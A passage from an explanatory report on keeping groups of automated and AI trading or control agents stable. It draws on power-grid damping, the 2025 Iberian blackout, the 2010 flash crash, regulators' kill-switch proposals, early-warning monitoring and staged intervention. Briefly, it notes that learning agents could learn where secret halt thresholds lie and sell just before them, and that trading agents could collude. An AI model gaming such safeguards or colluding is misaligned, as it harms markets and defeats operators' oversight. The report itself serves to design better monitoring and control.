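The central controllers also need to avoid all correcting the same fault. To do this, each one adds the unplanned flow of power out of its area to the frequency deviation multiplied by its area's share of the fast response. Suppose the failed plant is in an area that provides 10% of that response, or 1,500 megawatts per hertz. The area's own fast reserve supplies 100 megawatts and its neighbours send 900. The sum is −900 − 100 = −1,000 for this area and 900 − 900 = 0 for the rest, so only the controller in the area with the failure acts, and it replaces exactly the missing 1,000 megawatts.

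The separation of speeds makes the arrangement stable, but the central controller depends on the local ones. Suppose the local devices reduce any disturbance to 1/(1 + G) of its size, and the central controller responds to the remaining deviation with strength h once they have settled. Each central correction then multiplies the deviation by

1 − h/(1 + G).

With G = 3 and h = 3, the deviation falls to a quarter each time. If local devices drop out until G is 0.5, the multiplier is −1, so the deviation changes sign each time without shrinking. If G falls further, the swings grow. A marketplace that adds a slow layer above learning agents, such as a fee that it resets daily, faces this risk even if no agents leave. The agents may learn to respond less because the fee already corrects part of the deviation, and G then shrinks without anyone choosing to reduce it. The operator would need to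 measure G regularly and lower h as G falls.

If the central signal fails, local devices on the grid hold the frequency steady, though off target, until their reserve runs out. A system whose agents need the central signal to act safely would lack this protection.

### What regulators and researchers propose for AI agents

Proposals for AI agents mostly adapt these tools. Reid and colleagues discuss transaction delays and tiered breakers, which escalate as conditions worsen, for example from slower trading to a full stop. They also distinguish three settings by who can impose such rules: one organisation governs every agent, several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules, or agents interact on public infrastructure with no central authority. Delays and breakers need one of the first two settings, because nobody on the open internet can impose them on every agent. The framework includes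 no policy recommendations.

Hammond and colleagues suggest pausing agents, returning them to earlier strategies and staggering model updates. Returning to an earlier strategy can work even if few comply. For example, when retraining had raised the gain of each of five controllers from 0.3 to 0.4, the group gain was 2. Returning one controller to 0.3 would lower the group gain to 1.9, and the swings would slowly die out. But an old strategy was suited to the rivals it faced at the time, and it may do worse than the new one in a changed market. Staggered updates have stronger support, since the forecasting services on the bridge settled, however many there were, when they retrained one at a time.

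Financial regulators have turned to this subject quickly. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee told Parliament that AI in financial markets posed no systemic risk at that time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By 30 June 2026, Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, had said in *Agents of change* (2026) that the Bank's frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that a human could not realistically check every action they take.

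Breeden's speech raised the possibility of guardrails, "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches", that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The Bank is running simulations with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank to learn which features of AI agents cause herding. Breeden said this work could explore such guardrails, whether markets that use AI agents are resilient enough, and whether the agents' goals could include public policy objectives. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, listed the switches among measures "under consideration", which sounds closer to a decision than the speech does.

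In September, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026) reported that the governor, Andrew Bailey, wanted an AI kill switch before new rules arrive. Hall returned to the subject on 11 November, in a speech that the Bank of England lists as *Principals and Agents*. According to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026), he warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, meaning the willingness of others to buy and sell. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, notes that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control "multi-agent dynamics".

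Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee still regards the use of such agents in systemically important functions as limited, and wants safeguards to increase as firms give agents more authority. In a survey of financial firms by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 46% had agents that act within set restrictions, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Regulators therefore have time to prepare, though firms can expand an agent's permissions much faster than regulators can write rules.

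| Measure | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Exchange halts and price bands | Binding in the US; EU and UK exchanges must also be able to halt trading |
| A switch in each algorithmic trading firm that cancels all its orders | Binding in the EU, and the UK kept the rule after Brexit |
| The Financial Stability Board's 12 practices for adopting AI | Guidance, aimed at individual institutions |
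| A market-wide breaker or kill switch for faulty AI | A question under study at the Bank of England |
| Tiered breakers, reversion to earlier strategies, staggered updates | Research proposals |

The binding rules therefore already cover a single firm's runaway program, but when sound programs at many firms together cause a fall, the only binding rule that applies is a halt for everyone.

### Who holds the switch, and what it costs

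A trading halt that applies to everyone also stops people who need to trade. An investment fund whose clients want their money back must sell something, and if the shares it holds are frozen, it will sell whatever still trades, which spreads the fall. A halt aimed only at AI agents would spare the others, but it could remove buyers as well as sellers. In Aldridge's model, the firms that quote prices were slow to return after withdrawing, so a circuit breaker that lifts as soon as its own threshold is no longer breached may reopen a market with nobody ready to buy. The closest thing to a test of an AI-specific limit is the daily trading cap in Kohli's simulation. It made the worst falls smaller but, when used alone, was often in force.

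Traders can also game published thresholds. Deutsche Börse has traditionally kept the exact width of the price corridors on its Xetra exchange secret, and it ends its auctions at random moments. Secrecy makes it harder for traders to rush to trade before a threshold is reached, but also harder for honest firms to test their systems against it. Learning agents weaken this protection, because an agent that trains on live results can learn where trading tends to stop and then learn to sell just before that point, even if nobody intends it. Varying the threshold itself at random would make it harder to learn, but would also make halts somewhat less predictable for everyone.

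A rule on one exchange can also push activity, and part of the problem, onto other exchanges. In 2015, the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha introduced a random delay of 1 to 3 milliseconds for most incoming orders, while some orders that supplied liquidity could avoid it. Chen, Foley and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of a Millisecond*, found that fast firms used the delay to avoid unfavourable trades, and that costs rose on other exchanges. The power grid avoids this problem because a household can hardly switch to a different grid.

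To use an AI-specific switch, an operator first has to identify which systems to stop. EU exchanges must require members to mark algorithmic orders and identify the algorithm behind each one. The mark does not show whether twenty firms' algorithms run on the same provider's model, which an operator would need to know to stop a fault in that model. Business Quarter notes that institutions will also have to establish which system started a transaction, for whom, and with what authority, and that the committee considers liability for agents' bad transactions unresolved. The same questions would arise after a halt, when a customer asks who pays for a sale that did not go through.

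Even with good labels, someone needs the power to act. In Britain, exchanges run trading halts, the Financial Conduct Authority supervises the exchanges, and the Bank of England watches the system as a whole. Commons reported that Hall told Parliament in 2025 that the Bank would tend to take its concerns first to the firms involved and then to regulators. That order suits a trend that builds over months, but it would have been too slow on 7 January 2016, when China's stock market closed about two minutes after reopening.

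No British body can halt an agent that trades in Chicago or runs on servers abroad. Bailey told the G20 that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*). Separate venues can agree on one trigger, as US stock and futures exchanges do for market-wide halts, but those exchanges are in one country, use one index, and fall under regulators with legal power over all of them.

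## Monitoring for growing oscillation and stepping in

A group of systems often loses stability gradually, and an operator can detect this before any swing starts to grow by measuring how fast disturbances die out. Halts and price bands don't give this warning because they react to the size of a movement that has already begun. The operator can make the measurement from the shared variable alone, without knowing the rules each system follows.

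### The damping ratio

The damping ratio ζ measures how fast an oscillation dies away. If a swing follows e^(σt)·cos(ωt), where σ is its growth rate and ω its speed, then

ζ = −σ/√(σ² + ω²).

The swing shrinks if ζ is positive, keeps its size if ζ is zero and grows if ζ is negative. An operator can estimate ζ from two successive peaks on the same side, one full cycle apart. With δ as the natural logarithm of the first peak divided by the second,

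ζ = δ/√(4π² + δ²).

Successive peaks of 10, 8 and 6.4 shrink by a fifth each cycle. The logarithmic decrement is therefore δ = ln(1.25) = 0.223, which gives a damping ratio of about 3.5%, and the swing halves in about three cycles. Misreading the second peak by 0.5 would put the estimated damping ratio anywhere from 2.6% to 4.6%. Using the first and third peaks, and halving the logarithm of their ratio because they are two cycles apart, narrows the range to between 3.0% and 4.2% for the same reading error.

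On the voltage line, the damping ratio is 7.1% with six controllers at k = 0.3 and −3.0% with seven. An alarm set at 5% would not go off until the seventh controller had made the group unstable. To be able to add one more controller safely, the operator has to keep the group gain K below 1.7, where the damping ratio is 11%. The right alarm level depends on how much damping the largest likely change would remove.

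The operator also has to read the variable often enough to see the deviation change sign. With seven controllers, the deviation goes 10, −11, 12.1, −13.3, 14.6. An operator who reads only every second value sees 10, 12.1 and 14.6, which looks like an error that nobody is correcting, and might respond by raising the gain.

### How grid operators measure it

In a large power grid, generators in one region can speed up while those in another slow down, and power then swings back and forth between the regions. Operators track these swings with phasor measurement units, sensors that report voltage and frequency many times a second with satellite time stamps. Because the time stamps are synchronized, software can compare measurements from distant places, show which regions move against each other and estimate each swing's damping ratio. It can do this with data recorded after a disturbance or with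 the small fluctuations that are always present.

Several US grid planners require a damping ratio of at least 3%, at which a swing shrinks to 47% of its original size after four cycles. Australia's rules for control systems require at least 5% for swings of 0.6 Hz or faster, and require slower swings to halve within five seconds, which at 0.21 Hz means a damping ratio of about 10%. A limit in seconds suits an operator who has to act before the swing does damage, while a limit per cycle is easier to compare across systems.

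The peaks can give a misleading estimate if something outside the group drives the swing, which engineers call a forced oscillation. A faulty device that pushes the voltage up and down at a fixed rhythm produces peaks of constant size, so the estimate is zero even if the group is well damped. Operators need to find the source, because retuning the other systems will not remove the swing. A small test disturbance can distinguish a forced oscillation from poor damping, since in a well-damped group the disturbance dies away while the steady swing continues.

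### Signs that come earlier

Swings are often too small to measure. But small random disturbances hit most shared variables all the time, and how a variable responds to them changes as the group approaches its limit. The table assumes fresh readings and equally strong random disturbances at every step.

| Group gain (K) | Steps to halve a deviation | Correlation between successive readings | Variance, compared with K = 1 |
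|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.6 | 0.9 | 5.3 |
| 1.0 | under 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 1.3 |
| 1.8 | 3.1 | −0.8 | 2.8 |
| 1.95 | 13.5 | −0.95 | 10.3 |

The group recovers from disturbances more slowly near both stability limits, and the correlation between successive readings shows which limit is near. A value close to −1 means the group overcorrects, and one close to +1 means it hardly corrects. Variance is a weaker sign because it also rises when outside disturbances get stronger. With 100 readings, an operator can estimate a correlation of −0.5 to within about 0.09, precisely enough to distinguish it easily from −0.8.

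These signs help only if the operator can measure the group faster than it changes. Suppose the owners of six controllers retrain every night and each run raises k by 0.01. K then rises from 1.8 to 2.04 in four nights, so a weekly check would miss the whole approach to instability. The operator should therefore also record how many systems have updated their rules since the last complete measurement. If the group changes before each measurement is finished, the readings will always be out of date.

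### Correlation between advisers

Another warning sign is that systems with different owners start to act together. This is hard for a supervisor to detect because the evidence is in many firms' confidential client records. Kohli tested safeguards against synchronised selling in a simulation of AI wealth managers, and also worked out how to measure such joint behaviour without pooling the records.

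Each platform divides every client's net trade by that client's usual trade size and adds up the results. If the combined total for N clients on a given day is S, the average of S² over many days equals

N + N(N − 1)·ρ,

where ρ is the average correlation between two clients' trades. Dividing N² by that average gives the number of independent decision-makers that would be equally coordinated. With 1,000 clients and a ρ of only 0.01, the number is 91. With a ρ of 0.1 it is about 10.

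The supervisor needs only the total. A cryptographic method called secure aggregation lets platforms combine their sums without revealing them, and random noise added to the total hides any single client's contribution. The noise has less effect as the number of clients grows. In Kohli's simulation, with 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the noise changed the estimate by a median of 0.2%.

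Time is a bigger constraint. If the daily totals are independent and normally distributed, about three years of them (750) give a standard error of around 5%. One month gives about 31%, so a sudden rise in coordination could take a long time to detect.

The correlation between agents' trades is also a poor predictor of damage. Kohli measured 240 simulated economies for two and a half years each and tried to forecast the worst market falls that the agents would cause in the following two and a half. Correlation explained about 1% of the differences between economies. An index built from the size of the agents' combined trades, market volatility and the price impact of trading explained 56%. This makes sense because correlation ignores the size of trades, and a million clients who make tiny trades together do little harm. The index was still rough, with a typical error of 0.39 percentage points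 when the median fall was 0.87%. It also includes an estimate of the loop gain, but that did not improve the forecasts in these economies, where the gain was small.

The same private totals can trigger a circuit breaker that caps the agents' trading after heavy flows. With exact totals, the breaker cut the worst falls by 41%. With 10 million clients, noisy totals worked as well as exact ones at every privacy setting. With 100,000 clients and the strictest setting, the breaker cut the worst falls by only 24%, and noise tripped it on an extra 23% of days. Noise affects the breaker more than the correlation estimate because the breaker has to act on a single total, while the estimate averages hundreds. Nobody has yet run the method on real client data.

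### Testing long-run behaviour

An operator who has a model of the group can also check whether the group settles into one pattern of behaviour. *humancompatible.interconnect* (Nazarov, Quinn and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source toolkit for this. The user describes the AI systems, the people or agents who respond to them with given probabilities, and any delays and filters in between.

The toolkit then estimates a contraction factor, which is how much one step multiplies the distance, on average, between two copies of the group that start in different states and go through the same random events. If the factor is below one for every pair of starting states, the group settles into the same long-run distribution of behaviour wherever it starts.

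For example, when all seven voltage controllers act at once, the factor is 1.1. If each randomly picks the early or late half of the round, the average factor is 0.155, so the group passes easily, although the distance still grows in an occasional round.

Nazarov and colleagues built the toolkit mainly to check fairness, since long-run outcomes for two similar users can be equal only if those outcomes exist and don't depend on the starting conditions. A system that passes the test can still behave badly or fluctuate in the long run. Estimating the factor is also hard for large models. Methods with a proven error bound handle neural networks up to a few hundred units wide, and faster methods have no such bound. The toolkit tests a model, not a live system, and the response probabilities the user supplies go out of date when the agents retrain.

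### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Damping an oscillation can use up a different safety margin, as it did in Spain. At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, all of continental Spain and Portugal lost power. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the official investigation by the association of European grid operators, describes this as Europe's first blackout driven by rising voltage.

The grid had oscillated twice in the preceding half hour. From 12:03 to 12:08, voltage and power swung at 0.63 Hz, mainly within Spain and Portugal. From 12:19 to 12:22, Iberia swung against eastern Europe at 0.21 Hz, a frequency that grid operators already knew. Maio's *Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* reports that the first swing reached 30 kilovolts from peak to peak, and that the damping of the second turned negative at about 12:19.

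The second oscillation was a natural one that had lost its damping, but the first was probably forced. ENTSO-E calls it forced in *28 April blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2025), and Bialek blames a malfunctioning solar plant in *Iberian blackout* (2026). Maio, working from the panel's interim findings, considered the cause still uncertain.

The Spanish and French operators followed a joint protocol, and both oscillations died down. Gouverneur (2025) reports in *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* that voltage rose as a result but stayed within the permitted range.

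| Step | Why it helps damping | Effect on voltage |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnecting ten 400 kV lines | Ties the regions together more firmly | Up, because each line carries less current |
| Cutting exports to France, by 800 MW and later 500 MW | Puts less power across a weak link | Up, for the same reason |
| Disconnecting shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power | Raises the voltage, which strengthens the link | Up directly |

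The operators also switched the direct-current link to France, which had been imitating an ordinary line, to a fixed flow, as EPRI (2025) describes.

A power line produces a nearly constant amount of reactive power, which raises the voltage, and absorbs an amount proportional to the square of its current. Suppose a line produces 100 units and absorbs 120. If its current falls by a fifth, it absorbs only 77, so it goes from removing a net 20 units to adding 23.

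By 12:32 the oscillations had stopped, and a monitor that tracked only damping would have shown no problem. Then distributed wind and solar plants began to drop out, for reasons the investigators could not fully establish. At 12:32:57 a transformer in Granada tripped on its overvoltage protection, disconnecting 355 MW of generation. Many solar and wind plants absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, so each disconnection raised the voltage and caused others to disconnect. By 12:33:18 Spain had lost 2.5 GW. At 12:33:24, 27 seconds after the Granada trip, the last link to France shut down and the system collapsed.

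Staff had to connect shunt reactors by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was in use. The rest could have absorbed the excess reactive power, but operators had less than half a minute to deal with the cascade, which was too little time to connect it. They had half an hour to deal with the oscillations that came before.

The damping steps were one of many contributing factors. ENTSO-E also lists weak voltage control by conventional plants, badly set protection and a narrow gap between the permitted voltage and the level at which plants disconnect. Maio doubts that the oscillations caused the collapse directly, while Bialek names the overlooked interaction between oscillations and voltage as its direct cause. These accounts are compatible, since the damping steps did more harm than the oscillations. An operator who damps an oscillation should therefore also watch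 the other variables that the damping changes, and prepare a way to reverse those changes before starting.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The US stock market's sudden fall and recovery in 2010 began at 2:32 p.m., when a large investment firm started a single program to sell 75,000 E-mini futures, contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, according to a joint report by two US regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, quoted in *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017). *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) quotes the report's comparison of this sale, which took 20 minutes, with an earlier one of similar size that took account of price and time and needed more than five hours.

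| Time (p.m., New York) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The sale begins in an already nervous market |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | Futures fall by about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | Fast traders buy and resell over 27,000 contracts, mostly to each other |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders fall below 1% of the morning's level, and the exchange pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and futures prices steady and then recover |
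| 2:40 to 3:00 | Over 20,000 trades in some 300 shares and funds take place at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices |
| 3:08 | Futures are back near their earlier level |

The program's rule created a feedback loop because, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) explains, it responded to rising volume with more sell orders. To simplify, suppose each contract it sells leads to m contracts of trading in the next minute, as traders resell it to one another. The program then sells another 0.09m contracts, so its selling grows each minute once m exceeds about 11. Fast traders can push m very high without absorbing the selling. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that in the 14 seconds before the pause, they traded over 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more than before. Nobody knows how much of that trading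 the program's own sales set off.

Kirilenko and colleagues used records of every trade in the contract, including the account on each side, to identify the 16 busiest short-term traders. These traders' holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts, a small fraction of what the program had to sell. They bought at first, then sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause, while prices fell further. Slower intermediaries changed their behaviour that day, but the relationship between the fast traders' trades and price changes was the same as on the three days before. A monitor that looked for unusual behaviour by fast traders would therefore probably have found none.

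The final drop came within half a second. Duffy (2010), testifying for the exchange, CME, put it at 12.75 index points on sales of only 1,100 contracts. CME's software pauses trading if the next trades would set off a chain of automatic sell orders and move the price too far. During the five-second pause, traders could enter and cancel orders but not trade, and an auction then set the reopening price. The pause stopped the fall in futures, but it did not cover individual shares, many of which kept falling after futures began to recover.

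Misunderstood Finance (2010) quotes CME's objection to the regulators' account, which was that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume during the sale. But share of volume is a weak defence when the same contracts change hands many times. Short-term intermediaries together held fewer than 6,000 contracts at any time, while the program sold about 35,000 in 13 minutes.

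A better objection is that the program sold its other 40,000 contracts after the pause, while prices were recovering, so its selling alone cannot explain the fall. Kirilenko and colleagues also report a disagreement about how the program traded. The data firm Nanex argued that it never sold at whatever price buyers offered, but Menkveld and Yueshen found that about half its orders were market orders, which do that. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with manipulating the same market using orders he did not intend to execute, and he later pleaded guilty. How much he contributed to the crash is still disputed, and outsiders cannot rerun the day because they do not have the traders' programs. The evidence for a volume loop in a thin market is good, but nobody has shown that the crash would not have happened without the program's sale.

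### The order of intervention

An operator facing a growing swing should start with the step that disturbs the shared variable least and move to stronger ones only if the swing keeps growing. The steps, in order, are to freeze learning, lower the gain, fall back to a fixed rule, disconnect, and restart in stages. At a damping ratio of −1%, a swing doubles in about 11 cycles. That takes less than a minute on a power grid swinging at 0.21 Hz and about 11 days in a market that cycles daily, so software has to take the first steps in fast systems.

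**Freezing learning**, which has to cover memory as well as weights, leaves every system acting as before and shows whether learning causes the swing. If the swing keeps growing at the same rate, the current rules are unstable and the operator should take the next step. Freezing too late can preserve a bad rule. The learning voltage controller that met a 25-volt disturbance jumped from k = 0.3 to k = 2.49 in one update. If it were frozen there, it would multiply the deviation by −1.49 at every step. That controller's updates overshoot once the deviation passes 20 volts, so software should stop learning well before then, and the operator should keep earlier versions of the rule to restore.

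**Lowering the gain** by a third takes the seven controllers from K = 2.1 to 1.4, and the swing then shrinks by 60% per step. The cut fails if it reaches only some of the systems, or if the swing comes from too weak a response, as with the cruise controls that reacted too little to the car ahead. The cut can also be too large. If a process grows by 10% per step without control, it is stable only while K is between 0.1 and 2.1. Cutting K to 0.05 would stop the swing but leave the process growing by 5% per step.

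**Falling back to a fixed rule** means replacing the learned rule with a simpler one that the operator has already tested in the group. The usual mistake is to start the fixed rule from zero. If the learned rule is lowering the line voltage by 5 volts at the switch, the voltage jumps by 5 volts unless the fixed rule starts from the learned rule's output. The fixed rule may also be out of date, because the other systems have adapted to the learned rule. If many owners use the same vendor's default and the same trigger, their systems all switch at once and behave alike afterwards.

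**Disconnecting** a system stops its unwanted reactions, but also its useful work. Suppose solar power would raise the line's voltage by 35 volts, and the seven controllers cancel this by lowering it 5 volts each. If all seven disconnect at once, the voltage jumps by 35 volts and nothing is left to correct it. If they disconnect one at a time, with time for the others to adjust, the first jumps are smaller.

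| Controllers connected | Group gain (K) | Jump when the next one leaves (volts) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2.1 | 5 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 7 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 11.7 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 35 |

Removing one controller makes the group stable, and removing two gives it a comfortable margin. Each further removal does more harm because the remaining controllers hold larger shares. An operator should disconnect the fewest systems needed to stop the oscillation from growing, starting with any that are driving it.

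An emergency disconnection can backfire, as it did on the Iberian grid. When the frequency fell at 12:33:19, automatic systems cut off customers to bring demand back in line with supply. Bialek explains that those customers had been absorbing reactive power, so the cut raised the voltage, which was already too high, and tripped more generators. Markets have the same weakness, because a switch that stops every trading agent also cancels the buy orders that hold prices up.

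Restarting all seven controllers together would bring back the original swing. The operator should reconnect them one at a time, applying a small test change and waiting for the variable to settle before reconnecting the next. A test change of 1 volt leaves 0.1 volts after one step with three controllers, −0.5 with five and −0.8 with six. Stopping at five keeps the damping ratio near 22%. The operator should require a higher damping ratio to restart a system than to disconnect it. With a single threshold, the group may repeatedly switch on and off, as AWS's load balancers did during the 2025 outage.

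Spain and Portugal restored power in this way. Spain drew first on its links to France and Morocco, then on plants that can start without outside power. Portugal began with two such plants and then reconnected to Spain. According to Bialek, restoration took up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, after a collapse that lasted less than a minute and a half.

Learning should resume last, one system at a time and at a lower learning rate. Owners should label data from the incident and leave them out of ordinary retraining. Otherwise, the systems may learn that 35-volt jumps and missing neighbours are normal.
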